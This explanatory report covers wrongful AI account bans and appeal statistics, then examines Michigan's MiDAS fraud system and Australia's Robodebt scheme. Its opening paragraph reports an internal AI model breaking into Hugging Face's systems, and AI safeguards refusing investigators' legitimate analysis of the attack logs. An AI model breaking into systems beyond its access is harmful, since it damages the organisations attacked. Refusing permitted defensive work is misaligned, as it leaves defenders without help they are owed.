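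Wrongful refusals can also slow the response to an attack. An internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards treated the attack logs and exploit code as an attack and blocked much of the work, according to 凤凰网. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed about 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

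### Russian passport holders, October

In October several holders of Russian passports said that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after they completed identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) summarizes their reports, many of which the news outlet Meduza had collected. One paying subscriber, living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, reported being suspended without explanation immediately after submitting the passport. Others described similar experiences in Georgia and Armenia.

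A user in Georgia shared a message, supposedly from Anthropic, that cited "a large number of signals" associated with the account and said that staff had reviewed them. Nobody has independently authenticated the message. Even if it is genuine, the user could not have answered it, because it did not identify any of the signals.

Anthropic had not publicly addressed these complaints by the end of October, and its published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension. The sequence of events makes the passport an obvious possible cause, but Anthropic may have asked these users for identification because it already had doubts about their accounts, and Russian users whose checks went smoothly had no reason to post about it. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to compare suspension rates for Russian and other passport holders whose accounts looked alike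 before the check. If nationality was the cause, the suspensions might also raise questions of discrimination law. There was no report of a correction or of a search for other affected users.

### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Individual cases cannot show how often mistakes happen. Anthropic's half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and successful appeals may give a better idea. The table combines figures from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the company's transparency page, with percentages calculated from its rounded figures.

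| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

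Anthropic does not break these bans down by reason, but they cover violations of every kind, so most almost certainly had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. In both 2025 editions, Anthropic's description of the bans mentioned only violations of its usage policy. From January 2026, it also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its regional policy. If Anthropic only started counting these other violations then, that may explain part of the later increase.

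Anthropic's share of wrongful bans is probably higher than the last column's figure of fewer than four in every thousand, because that figure leaves out wrongly banned users who did not appeal. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026, and some innocent users will have given up or moved to a competitor.

The share of successful appeals has a different problem, because users choose whether to appeal, and this biases the figure in an unknown direction. If innocent users are more likely to appeal, 10.6% is higher than the error rate among all bans. It could be too low if spammers appeal routinely because it takes almost no effort, while honest users give up.

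If reviewers decided every appeal correctly and every ban that nobody appealed was justified, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in six months. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number could be even higher, because a reviewer who sees the same evidence as the classifier and applies the same mistaken idea of what an attack looks like will probably reject a good appeal. To narrow the range, someone would have to check a sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

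To work out how likely she was to be wrongly banned, a legitimate user would need both an accurate count of wrongful bans and the number of legitimate users Anthropic has.

The success rate of appeals more than tripled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become better at finding them, or it may have reversed one large error in bulk. Readers can't tell from the totals which of these explains the increase. Nor can they tell how common errors are in cases like the tester's, because a high error rate among a few thousand cybersecurity bans would barely change the overall rate for 11.4 million bans.

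### Whether publicity reopens cases

In Log4j's case, OpenAI restored the account after a public outcry, which fits users' frequent complaint that a company takes an appeal seriously only after it attracts public attention. But an ordinary appeal might also have taken 11 days, so the order of events does not show that the outcry made the difference.

The forum cases show more about how users got a response than about how their cases ended. OpenAI staff replied to Kanon0917, cucumberEl and onect, who had all complained of silence or automated answers, after they posted publicly. Staff followed up on the first two cases and confirmed that a specialized team was reviewing the third. But none of the threads records a restored account, and Madbaron got public replies from staff and still lost. The Daybreak users got an official explanation, but several were still locked out when they last posted.

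Most reversals happen without publicity. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and few of those users are likely to have had much of an audience. OpenAI restored accounts on June 5 without requiring each owner to complain in public. Publicity seems to help users get a person to review their case, but its effect on that person's decision is less clear. A proper test would use the companies' records to compare response times and results for similar users who did and did not post.

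Even if the advantage were only getting a reply, it would be unfair to people who cannot use it. Log4j owned the television and could describe the work freely, but the hypothetical tester would have to say publicly that she was examining a hospital's patient website. That would break her client's confidence and might alert attackers to an unfixed flaw.

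## How did Michigan's unemployment system come to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide who had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The agency later reversed almost 44,000 fraud findings from that period. Court records and the state's reviews of its own decisions show in detail how the mistakes happened.

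The agency was short of money and staff. Carr explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession. State auditors had also found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. According to Bridge Magazine, the agency laid off a third of its workforce the year before MiDAS started. Fraud cases then more than tripled, from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014.

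### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

MiDAS followed "logic trees", which are sets of if-then rules. The agency wrote these rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded them. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan drew on the agency's records and testimony to describe the process.

The agency first compared what people had told it with what their employers had reported. When the two accounts differed, MiDAS or an agency employee opened a case. A discrepancy was weak evidence of fraud, since the employer might have made a mistake, or the two sides might honestly disagree about whether the worker had quit.

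Some disagreements existed only because of how the agency handled wages. People claim unemployment benefits by the week, but the agency often had only quarterly wage figures from employers. In those cases, MiDAS spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, a practice known as income spreading (Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar averaging). Bridge Magazine describes Kevin Grifka, an electrician who earned $9,407.13 in the first part of a 13-week quarter in 2014, then lost his job and earned nothing for the rest of the quarter. Spread evenly, his wages came to about $724 a week, so he seemed to have been working while he claimed benefits.

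MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reproduced the questions in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). One asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. Another asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, with possible answers including "I needed the money". MiDAS treated certain answers as intentional fraud, even if the claimant also denied intentionally giving false information. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, told Bridge Magazine that "I needed the money" was one of those answers. Almost everyone who has lost a job needs money, so the answer could not distinguish honest claimants from dishonest ones.

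Claimants also lost if they did not answer within 10 days, or 14 if they had chosen paper over electronic messages. After the deadline, MiDAS issued a finding that they had knowingly lied or concealed information, which put the burden of proof on them.

The penalty could be four times the overpayment. MiDAS recorded that one claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, which is what averaging her earnings would produce. Cole did not answer the questionnaire, and says it never arrived. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824.

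### What the notices left out

The agency did not explain in the questionnaire why it suspected fraud, so a claimant could not tell which week, employer or payment she needed to explain. She could add a statement and evidence, but had to guess what would be relevant. The questionnaire also gave no warning that the agency would treat a failure to respond as fraud.

After finding fraud, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had paid too much. The other accused the claimant of misleading the agency or hiding information, but didn't explain why the agency thought she had done so on purpose. Intent separates fraud from an honest mistake, so the notices omitted the reason she most needed to answer. They stated the 30-day deadline for appeals but not that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.

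Many people did not see the notices in time. MiDAS searched claims going back six years, so it accused people who had long since returned to work and had no reason to check their benefits accounts. Evidence in *Cahoo* indicated that the agency emailed people who had chosen electronic messages, but the emails only told them to check their accounts. It wrote to the others at the last address it had. Claimants' lawyers had originally alleged that the agency posted questionnaires online without sending an email or letter.

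Claimants were partly responsible for missing these messages. They had agreed to keep their addresses current and check their accounts, and Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. But the agency also ignored signs that its letters were not arriving. It took almost $6,000 from Kristen Mendyk's wages and tax refunds while several of its letters to her came back as undeliverable. Another claimant, Michelle Davison, gave the agency a new address by phone in December 2014. The agency sent its next fraud finding there but never resent the questionnaire she said she had missed.

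The state's Auditor General criticized the notices in April 2016. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the audit found the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that poor notice in 2014 kept people from appealing on time.

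### Collecting before checking

If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent her a demand for the money, with interest. It then intercepted her state and federal tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages. Several claimants said they first learned of the accusation when money went missing.

Appealing on time did not always prevent this. The Michigan Supreme Court gives an example in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In two notices dated December 3, 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested online before the deadline. The state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015, before properly considering his evidence. In September the agency decided that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money.

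### Who could have stopped it

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions, which an examiner would review before they took effect. Even under that plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to overrule the computer. The agency dropped the examiner's review. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and to offer fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. The agency's new questionnaire suited automated fraud findings.

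Employees handled some cases, but they applied the same logic trees. In December 2014, an employee typed into MiDAS the answers that Hyon Pak, a claimant, had handwritten two years earlier. About four hours later, MiDAS closed Pak's cases with findings of fraud. The employee's involvement did not mean anyone had considered whether Pak had committed fraud.

Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he advised against the fraud logic trees but that his advice "went unheeded". In the district court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Lawson found it unclear whether Geskey had given this advice to agency director Sharon Moffett-Massey, her predecessor, or both. Geskey also said he had not reviewed whether income spreading was legal.

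Later in the process, the people who dealt with claimants had little power to help. Debra Singleton, who led the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she could not stop a collection. Her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and phone customer service. The bankruptcy unit sent files to the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud findings were sound. Grifka took his pay stubs and layoff notice to an agency office three times and still lost a tax refund of about $8,500, which the agency eventually returned.

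Judges could overturn a finding on appeal, but doing so did not change the rule that had produced it. The agency should have seen from the high rate of successful appeals that something was wrong. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), state auditors found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. The backlog of appeals of all kinds had passed 26,000 by April 2015.

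Moffett-Massey turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The next month, a US Labor Department official warned her that every fraud finding required a full investigation, that the claimant must first have a chance to reply, and that an automated system could not make the decision. She defended the practice as legal, replying that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

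### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure, that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a 2016 review in which the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings (Associated Press, 2017). The Sixth Circuit later credited this review to the Auditor General, but FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency did it. An agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, which makes the figure more credible.

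In early 2017 the agency turned to reviewing cases that the computer had flagged and staff had also handled. It described the results that May in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In August it announced the results for both groups in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The combined number of reversals comes from the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

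| Review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, automated findings | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Progress by May 2017, staff involved | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 total, automated findings | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| August 2017 total, investigator involved | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| August 2017 total, both groups | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

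The August totals seem to include the earlier reviews, so adding the rows would count some cases twice. If all 22,427 cases from the first review are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the other automated findings, which would explain why the overall rate fell from 93% to 85%. The agency may also have reclassified some cases. In May it described about 22,000 automated cases and 28,000 involving staff, but by August the automated group had grown by almost 18,000 and the staff group had shrunk. The agency did not explain the change in its August announcement.

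Other accounts mix up these groups. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applies the 85% rate to all 62,784 cases, but that rate covers only the automated ones. Open Minds gives an "error rate" of 92%, which is the share of appealed fraud findings that judges did not uphold, including those they changed or sent back to the agency. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* puts the share that judges reversed or dismissed at 64%. The August review excluded people who had appealed, so its figures and the appeal figures describe different claimants.

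The agency accused some people more than once, so there were fewer people than cases. According to the Small Business Association, the 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people. The agency left 18,856 findings in place. Even if each of those was against a different person, at least 31,000 people had every finding against them reversed.

A reversal did not always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have owed the overpayment, but not a fraud penalty. In other cases, the agency reversed its finding because it could not get weekly wage records from the employer. Some of those people may have committed fraud, but the agency could not show it without the records.

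### Separating the causes

Income spreading, the only cause that has been quantified, accounted for 72% of the reversals the agency had made by May 2017 in cases with staff involvement. By then, the Labor Department had disallowed the practice as proof that someone had worked while claiming benefits. The agency did not publish a similar breakdown for the fully automated cases.

Better wage data would not have been enough to prevent false accusations, because MiDAS treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as proof of fraud. A claimant whose employer had reported every week correctly could still have made an honest mistake on her claim, moved house, and missed the questionnaire, and MiDAS would have classified the mistake as deliberate fraud. An AI company would make a similar error if it treated a user's failure to answer a security question as proof that she was planning an attack.

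Clearer notices would have let more people defend themselves, but only if someone at the agency considered their answers. Grifka brought the evidence to the agency, and at first it didn't help him.

Early collection made false findings much more harmful, though it did not cause them. If the agency had waited to collect until it had decided Bauserman's protest, he would still have spent months worrying about a mistaken accusation, but he would have kept his tax refund.

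The effect of the lack of human judgment is less clear. The agency reversed 44% of findings that involved an investigator, about half the rate for automated findings, so people may have prevented some mistakes. But investigators may also have received stronger cases. And 44% is still a very high error rate, which is unsurprising because staff applied the same averaging and the same rule about silence as the automated system.

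### What the courts decided

Claimants brought three main lawsuits. *Zynda v. Arwood*, in federal court, sought to change the agency's future conduct and could not win compensation for past losses. On January 11, 2017, Judge Robert Cleland ordered the agency to stop collecting on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice, according to the Associated Press (2017). That week, the governor signed a law against fraud findings made without human involvement. The agency settled in February, agreeing to review the cases, end income spreading, and give people proper notice and a chance to respond before collecting. The agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) that the agreement reflected many changes it had already made since 2015. The settlement did not decide whether MiDAS had violated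 the constitutional right to due process.

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS* sought damages from officials and contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim against agency officials proceed. The court reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the officials had ended people's benefits and seized their tax refunds without first giving them a real chance to respond, and any reasonable official would have known this was unlawful.

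The district court refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and it dismissed Pak's claim. Evidence later showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and that the agency had sent them notices months or years before it took their money or denied them new benefits. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit therefore granted the last two officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices met the constitutional standard, though the district court had found in 2021 that the questionnaires did not.

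The contractors, FAST and CSG, argued that the agency had made the rules, so it alone was responsible. The district court refused to dismiss them from the case on that ground. FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and developed its letter templates, and CSG had managed the project and monitored the system's performance. In the district court's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, Judge Lawson had ruled that the contractors acted under state authority, which allowed claimants to sue private companies over a constitutional right. But the court had not found FAST or CSG liable, and the claims against them were still pending in June 2023.

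The state court case *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* did lead to compensation. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution, because no other adequate remedy existed. Two of the dissenting justices thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The court assumed for the purpose of its ruling that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights.

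Michigan agreed that October to pay $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. According to Carr, it covered about 3,000 people, an average of under $7,000 each before any legal fees.

### Who was left without a remedy

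The settlement covered only a small share of the people the agency had wrongly accused. The Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that claimants had to act within six months of first losing money, which excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before March 9, 2015. By then MiDAS had been running for 17 months. Someone who learned of the accusation only when the agency took her tax refund might have needed most of those six months to find out what had happened.

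People outside the settlement could still get refunds if the agency reversed its findings. In August 2017, the agency said it was returning more than $20.8 million. Many people were owed nothing because the agency had never collected from them. It owed refunds in only 13% of the staff-involved cases it had reversed by May 2017. Democrats in the state legislature pointed out that the refunds left out costs such as late-payment charges and court fees. They also said, as Michigan Building Trades reported, that false accusations had driven some families into foreclosure or bankruptcy.

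Bankruptcy could also make a finding harder to undo. Mendyk maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake, but in April 2017, two months after the *Zynda* settlement, she signed an agreement in her bankruptcy case admitting fraud and promising to pay the agency $6,793.70.

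## How did Australia's Robodebt scheme raise unlawful debts, and why did appeals not stop it?

Robodebt was the popular name for a program the Australian government began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the national benefits office, with those their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures did not match, the government often demanded money back. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Its author, Terry Carney, is a law professor who ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member in 2017, so he knows it well but is not neutral.

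The government had matched these records before Robodebt, but staff investigated the mismatches and raised about 20,000 debts a year. Robodebt removed most of that investigation, and Carney reports that it then raised as many as 20,000 debts in a week.

### How averaging created false debts

Benefits for working-age Australians depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered much longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing these figures evenly across the period, a method called income averaging. Michigan's income spreading did the same with weeks.

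To see what goes wrong, suppose a simplified rule lets a claimant earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then cuts the benefit by 60 cents for every dollar above that. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has no income, so she owes nothing.

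If the tax record shows only the yearly total, averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no job. Each of her benefit payments now looks too large by 60% of A$850, which is A$510. Her false debt is:

(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.6 × 13 = A$6,630

Someone else with the same yearly total might really have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while claiming, and that person would owe A$6,630. The tax record is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one occurred.

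Averaging can also miss a real debt. Suppose a claimant earns A$650 in one fortnight, does not report it, and earns nothing else that year. Under the same rule she owes A$300, but her average income is A$25 a fortnight, well below the allowance.

The method works for people with steady earnings. But Carney notes that the departments already held data showing that many claimants' incomes varied, which is unsurprising for a benefit people claim when they lose work.

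### Who had to prove what

The letters asked people to check the tax office's figures on a website and correct them if necessary. Some reviews went back to 2010, so a person might need payslips from a job she had left six years earlier. If she did not answer, or could not find the payslips, the department averaged the tax office's figures. The early letters did not explain that it would do this.

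Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The law required the government to have evidence that it had overpaid someone before it claimed the money back. The government could have asked employers for payroll records, as its staff had often done before, but under Robodebt it left that work to recipients. When a recipient did not reply, the department still had only a yearly total, which could not establish the person's income in any particular fortnight.

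The government collected many debts by reducing people's benefits or taking their tax refunds, and it sent others to private debt collectors. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, said on television in December 2016 that people with debts "may end up in prison", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Someone who could not find old payslips might reasonably have paid a debt she did not owe.

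### The warnings inside government

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year still stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the department draft advice that it could not lawfully base debts on averaging alone. The department never had the advice finalized.

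Officials had a financial reason not to examine the scheme closely. The government had already budgeted for its expected savings, which Carney puts at A$4 billion or more.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the scheme in April 2017. The report criticized the unclear letters and the lack of help for people using the website, and recommended improvements, but it did not say that averaging was unlawful. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's office had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of its reports, and did not use the strong powers it already had.

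The report may even have helped keep the scheme going, because the government could present it as an independent review that had recommended only fixes. Clearer letters made it easier for people to send in payslips, but those who could not still received debts based on averaged income.

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The government had started 220,439 reviews by then, and it went on to start another 928,751, about four-fifths of the total. Not every review produced a debt, but the government could have spared most of the people it reviewed if it had stopped then.

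### Why winning an appeal did not change the system

Very few people reached an independent tribunal. The department first made people ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, although the law did not require this. They then needed a legally required internal review by a more senior officer. Carney adds that the department often delayed or refused to make the formal decision that people needed before they could appeal outside the department.

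Only about one in 2,000 debts, or roughly 400 of the 794,000, reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal charged nothing for benefits cases, and it could re-examine the facts and replace the department's decision. Nobody knows how many people gave up during the internal reviews, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its records. Even to count the tribunal cases, staff had to search files by hand for people whose income was suspiciously identical in every fortnight.

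From 2017, tribunal members began to find the method unlawful. Carney counted about 210 first-level tribunal rulings against the scheme. The department appealed none of them and continued averaging.

The tribunal's rules made this possible. A first-level ruling applied only to that case, and the tribunal held those hearings in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal to the second level would have led to a public hearing, and if the department had lost there, it would have had to apply the ruling to everyone. The Royal Commission found that the department avoided appeals for this reason. The 210 defeats it accepted affected only about one debt in every 3,800, but losing one public appeal could have ended the scheme.

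The tribunal reached the right result for the people who won, but people who received letters later could not read or cite those rulings, so they had to find the flaw in the method themselves. Their lawyers might not have known much more. Even Peter Hanks, the experienced barrister who brought the two court challenges, lacked important details of how the system calculated debts.

Other forms of pressure failed too. Recipients campaigned online under the name #NotMyDebt, but ministers resisted. Parliamentary committees looked into the scheme, but in Carney's view they lacked the expert submissions and staff to find the legal flaw.

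### The court case that ended averaging

The government could avoid a ruling in court as well. After Madeleine Masterton brought the first court challenge in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, and her case ended without a judgment on averaging. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken.

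In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. The following week, on November 27, it agreed to court orders in *Amato v Commonwealth* that declared its demand for Amato's debt invalid. According to the orders, the decision was irrational in the legal sense because the official who raised the debt had no evidence capable of proving it. The government closed the scheme in mid-2020.

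About 210 tribunal rulings had failed to stop the scheme. Amato's case succeeded because it produced a public court order on a legal point common to hundreds of thousands of debts, but that order came more than three years after the automated system started. Hanks has pointed out that in 1977 an unemployed school leaver won a comparable ruling against the government from Australia's highest court within months, before most of the country's modern system of administrative appeals existed.

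### Repayments and compensation

The government had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 class action settlement. Katherine Prygodicz led the class action after the government had twice pursued her for a debt of more than A$14,000.

The claimants later appealed for more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026. With legal and administrative costs, the second settlement comes to A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

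According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people will share the new compensation, or A$3,800 each on average. The government planned to pay them before the end of 2026 and to pass a law exempting the money from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, Centrelink might have counted the compensation as income and cut people's benefits. AAP also reports that victims went without food or fell deeply into debt, and that some died by suicide.

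### What the Royal Commission recommended

In her July 2023 report, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 56 recommendations. The government accepted all of them, at least in principle. Two deal directly with automated decisions.

Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It adds three safeguards for any department that automates decisions:

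- People affected by a decision should have a clear path to seek review.
- The department's website should disclose that it uses automated decisions and explain in plain language how the process works.
- The department should make its business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine how the systems work technically and whether they are fair, unbiased and usable.

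With a plain-language explanation, the woman in the example would have known that the department had averaged her income, and she could have pointed out that she had no job when she claimed. Experts scrutinising the rules could have exposed the averaging even if she had never appealed. But both recommendations are only that the government "consider" new laws or a new body, so it could accept them without promising to create either.

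Holmes also suggested ending the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. The government refused, arguing that ministers must be able to speak frankly in private. A government could therefore keep important details of a future scheme secret in the same way.

### What Australia had enacted by late 2026

Most of Australia's reform has been to its appeals system. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. It can publish anonymized reasons for important benefits rulings, and its president can send significant cases to a senior panel whose decisions other members must take into account. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. A department that receives such a report has three months to explain what it has done.

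These changes make it much harder for a department to hide a series of defeats, but they depend on the tribunal using its powers. The tribunal finalized 4,358 benefits cases from its opening to the end of June 2025, and had published 104 benefits rulings by the end of July. Second-level benefits hearings are no longer public.

Parliament also strengthened the Ombudsman in 2025 by requiring officials to assist its investigations and widening its access to agency records. These changes would help an Ombudsman who wanted to challenge a scheme, but in 2017 the office did not use the considerable powers it already had.

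There has been less progress on automation itself.

| Recommended by the Royal Commission | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consistent legal framework | No general law; a government promise from July 2026 to develop a framework |
| Clear path to review | Tribunal review of individual benefits decisions; no separate way to challenge an automated system |
| Plain-language disclosure | A limited duty to disclose automation in privacy policies, starting December 10 |
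| Rules and algorithms open to experts | No general requirement |
| Body to monitor and audit automated decisions | No body with this specific role; stronger general powers for the Ombudsman |

The new privacy duty may apply to ordinary software as well as AI, even when a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. But Carney thinks it might require an agency to disclose only that it uses automation, not how the system works. Such a notice would not have revealed Robodebt's averaging.

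Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on September 7 that would go further. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes government-wide rules on transparency and review, and a requirement that humans be able to override high-risk automated decisions. Chaney argues that the danger is current, because for much of a year an algorithm decided older people's aged-care funding and staff could not correct its mistakes. OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no progress since she introduced the bill.

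### Carney's criticism of the planned reforms

Carney thinks the new tribunal protects individuals better than the old one did, but he doubts it could stop another mass error. He asks what would happen if a future scheme had all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. Robodebt ended because averaging broke the law. A court might have no reason to stop a scheme that applied a lawful rule to faulty data. The victims would depend on a tribunal that few of them reach, and then on a department's willingness to act on the tribunal's report.

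Two recent cases give some idea of how the reformed system performs. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled on how Centrelink had been assigning earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit periods. The government fairly quickly paused recovery of the affected debts, and the new tribunal reported the problem to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, in its first report of a systemic issue. The Council declined to hold an inquiry. Parliament eventually settled the matter with a retrospective law and a compensation scheme.

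The tribunal did not catch the second problem. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who broke certain rules, but the employment department's software kept treating cancellation as mandatory. The Ombudsman criticized the department for taking 10 months to pause the cancellations after recognizing the error. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that some of the suspended penalties would resume in late October. The department said it was making the necessary computer changes and improving staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

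The two cases support Carney's view that the government cannot rely on individual appeals to find systemic errors. He wants a regulator that looks for harm without waiting for complaints and can enforce its findings. He objects that the government's 2024 consultation paper on automated decisions hardly considered who would monitor or enforce the rules, and the government's July 2026 promise gave too few details to reassure him.

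Carney also rejects the common proposal to apply stricter rules only to high-risk decisions. The errors in the overlapping pay periods were often small in any one fortnight, so an official might have classed them as low risk. But they built up over years and affected at least 100,000 payments. Chaney (2026) disagrees and, in *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, proposes "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements" so that agencies can still gain from automation. A tiered system could meet part of Carney's objection if it measured risk by the total harm a system might do rather than the size of a single mistake.

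Carney is skeptical of consulting the public before a scheme begins, although many experts recommend it. A government that expects large savings will probably keep its plan secret until it announces the budget, and by then it has a strong interest in going ahead. He suggests introducing such schemes as trials and changing them in response to user feedback. The finance department would then have to accept that the savings might shrink, which he admits would be politically difficult.

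His most demanding proposal is that welfare agencies disclose their algorithms without exception, even when a private company owns the software. If no supplier will agree, he says, the government should build its own system. One of his examples is a formula that sorts unemployed people into levels of job support. The government has kept the formula secret and published no error rates for it, and people cannot appeal the result to the tribunal. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the formula.

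However, Carney does not want an appeal against every automated step. If software only selects people for a fraud investigation, he would have a regulator check it for bias but would not let people contest their selection, because it harms them no more than selection by a human investigator would. He also limits his case for full disclosure to welfare and similar services, and accepts that fields such as customs may need different rules. A smuggler could use published inspection rules to avoid a search, whereas a benefits claimant who learned that Centrelink was averaging her income could use that information to correct a false debt.

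## How much procedure is justified when a wrong approval could help an attacker?

Most people who ask an AI company for restricted capabilities are probably honest, but some will lie about who they are or what they want. If the company believes those lies, it may help the people telling them attack somebody else.

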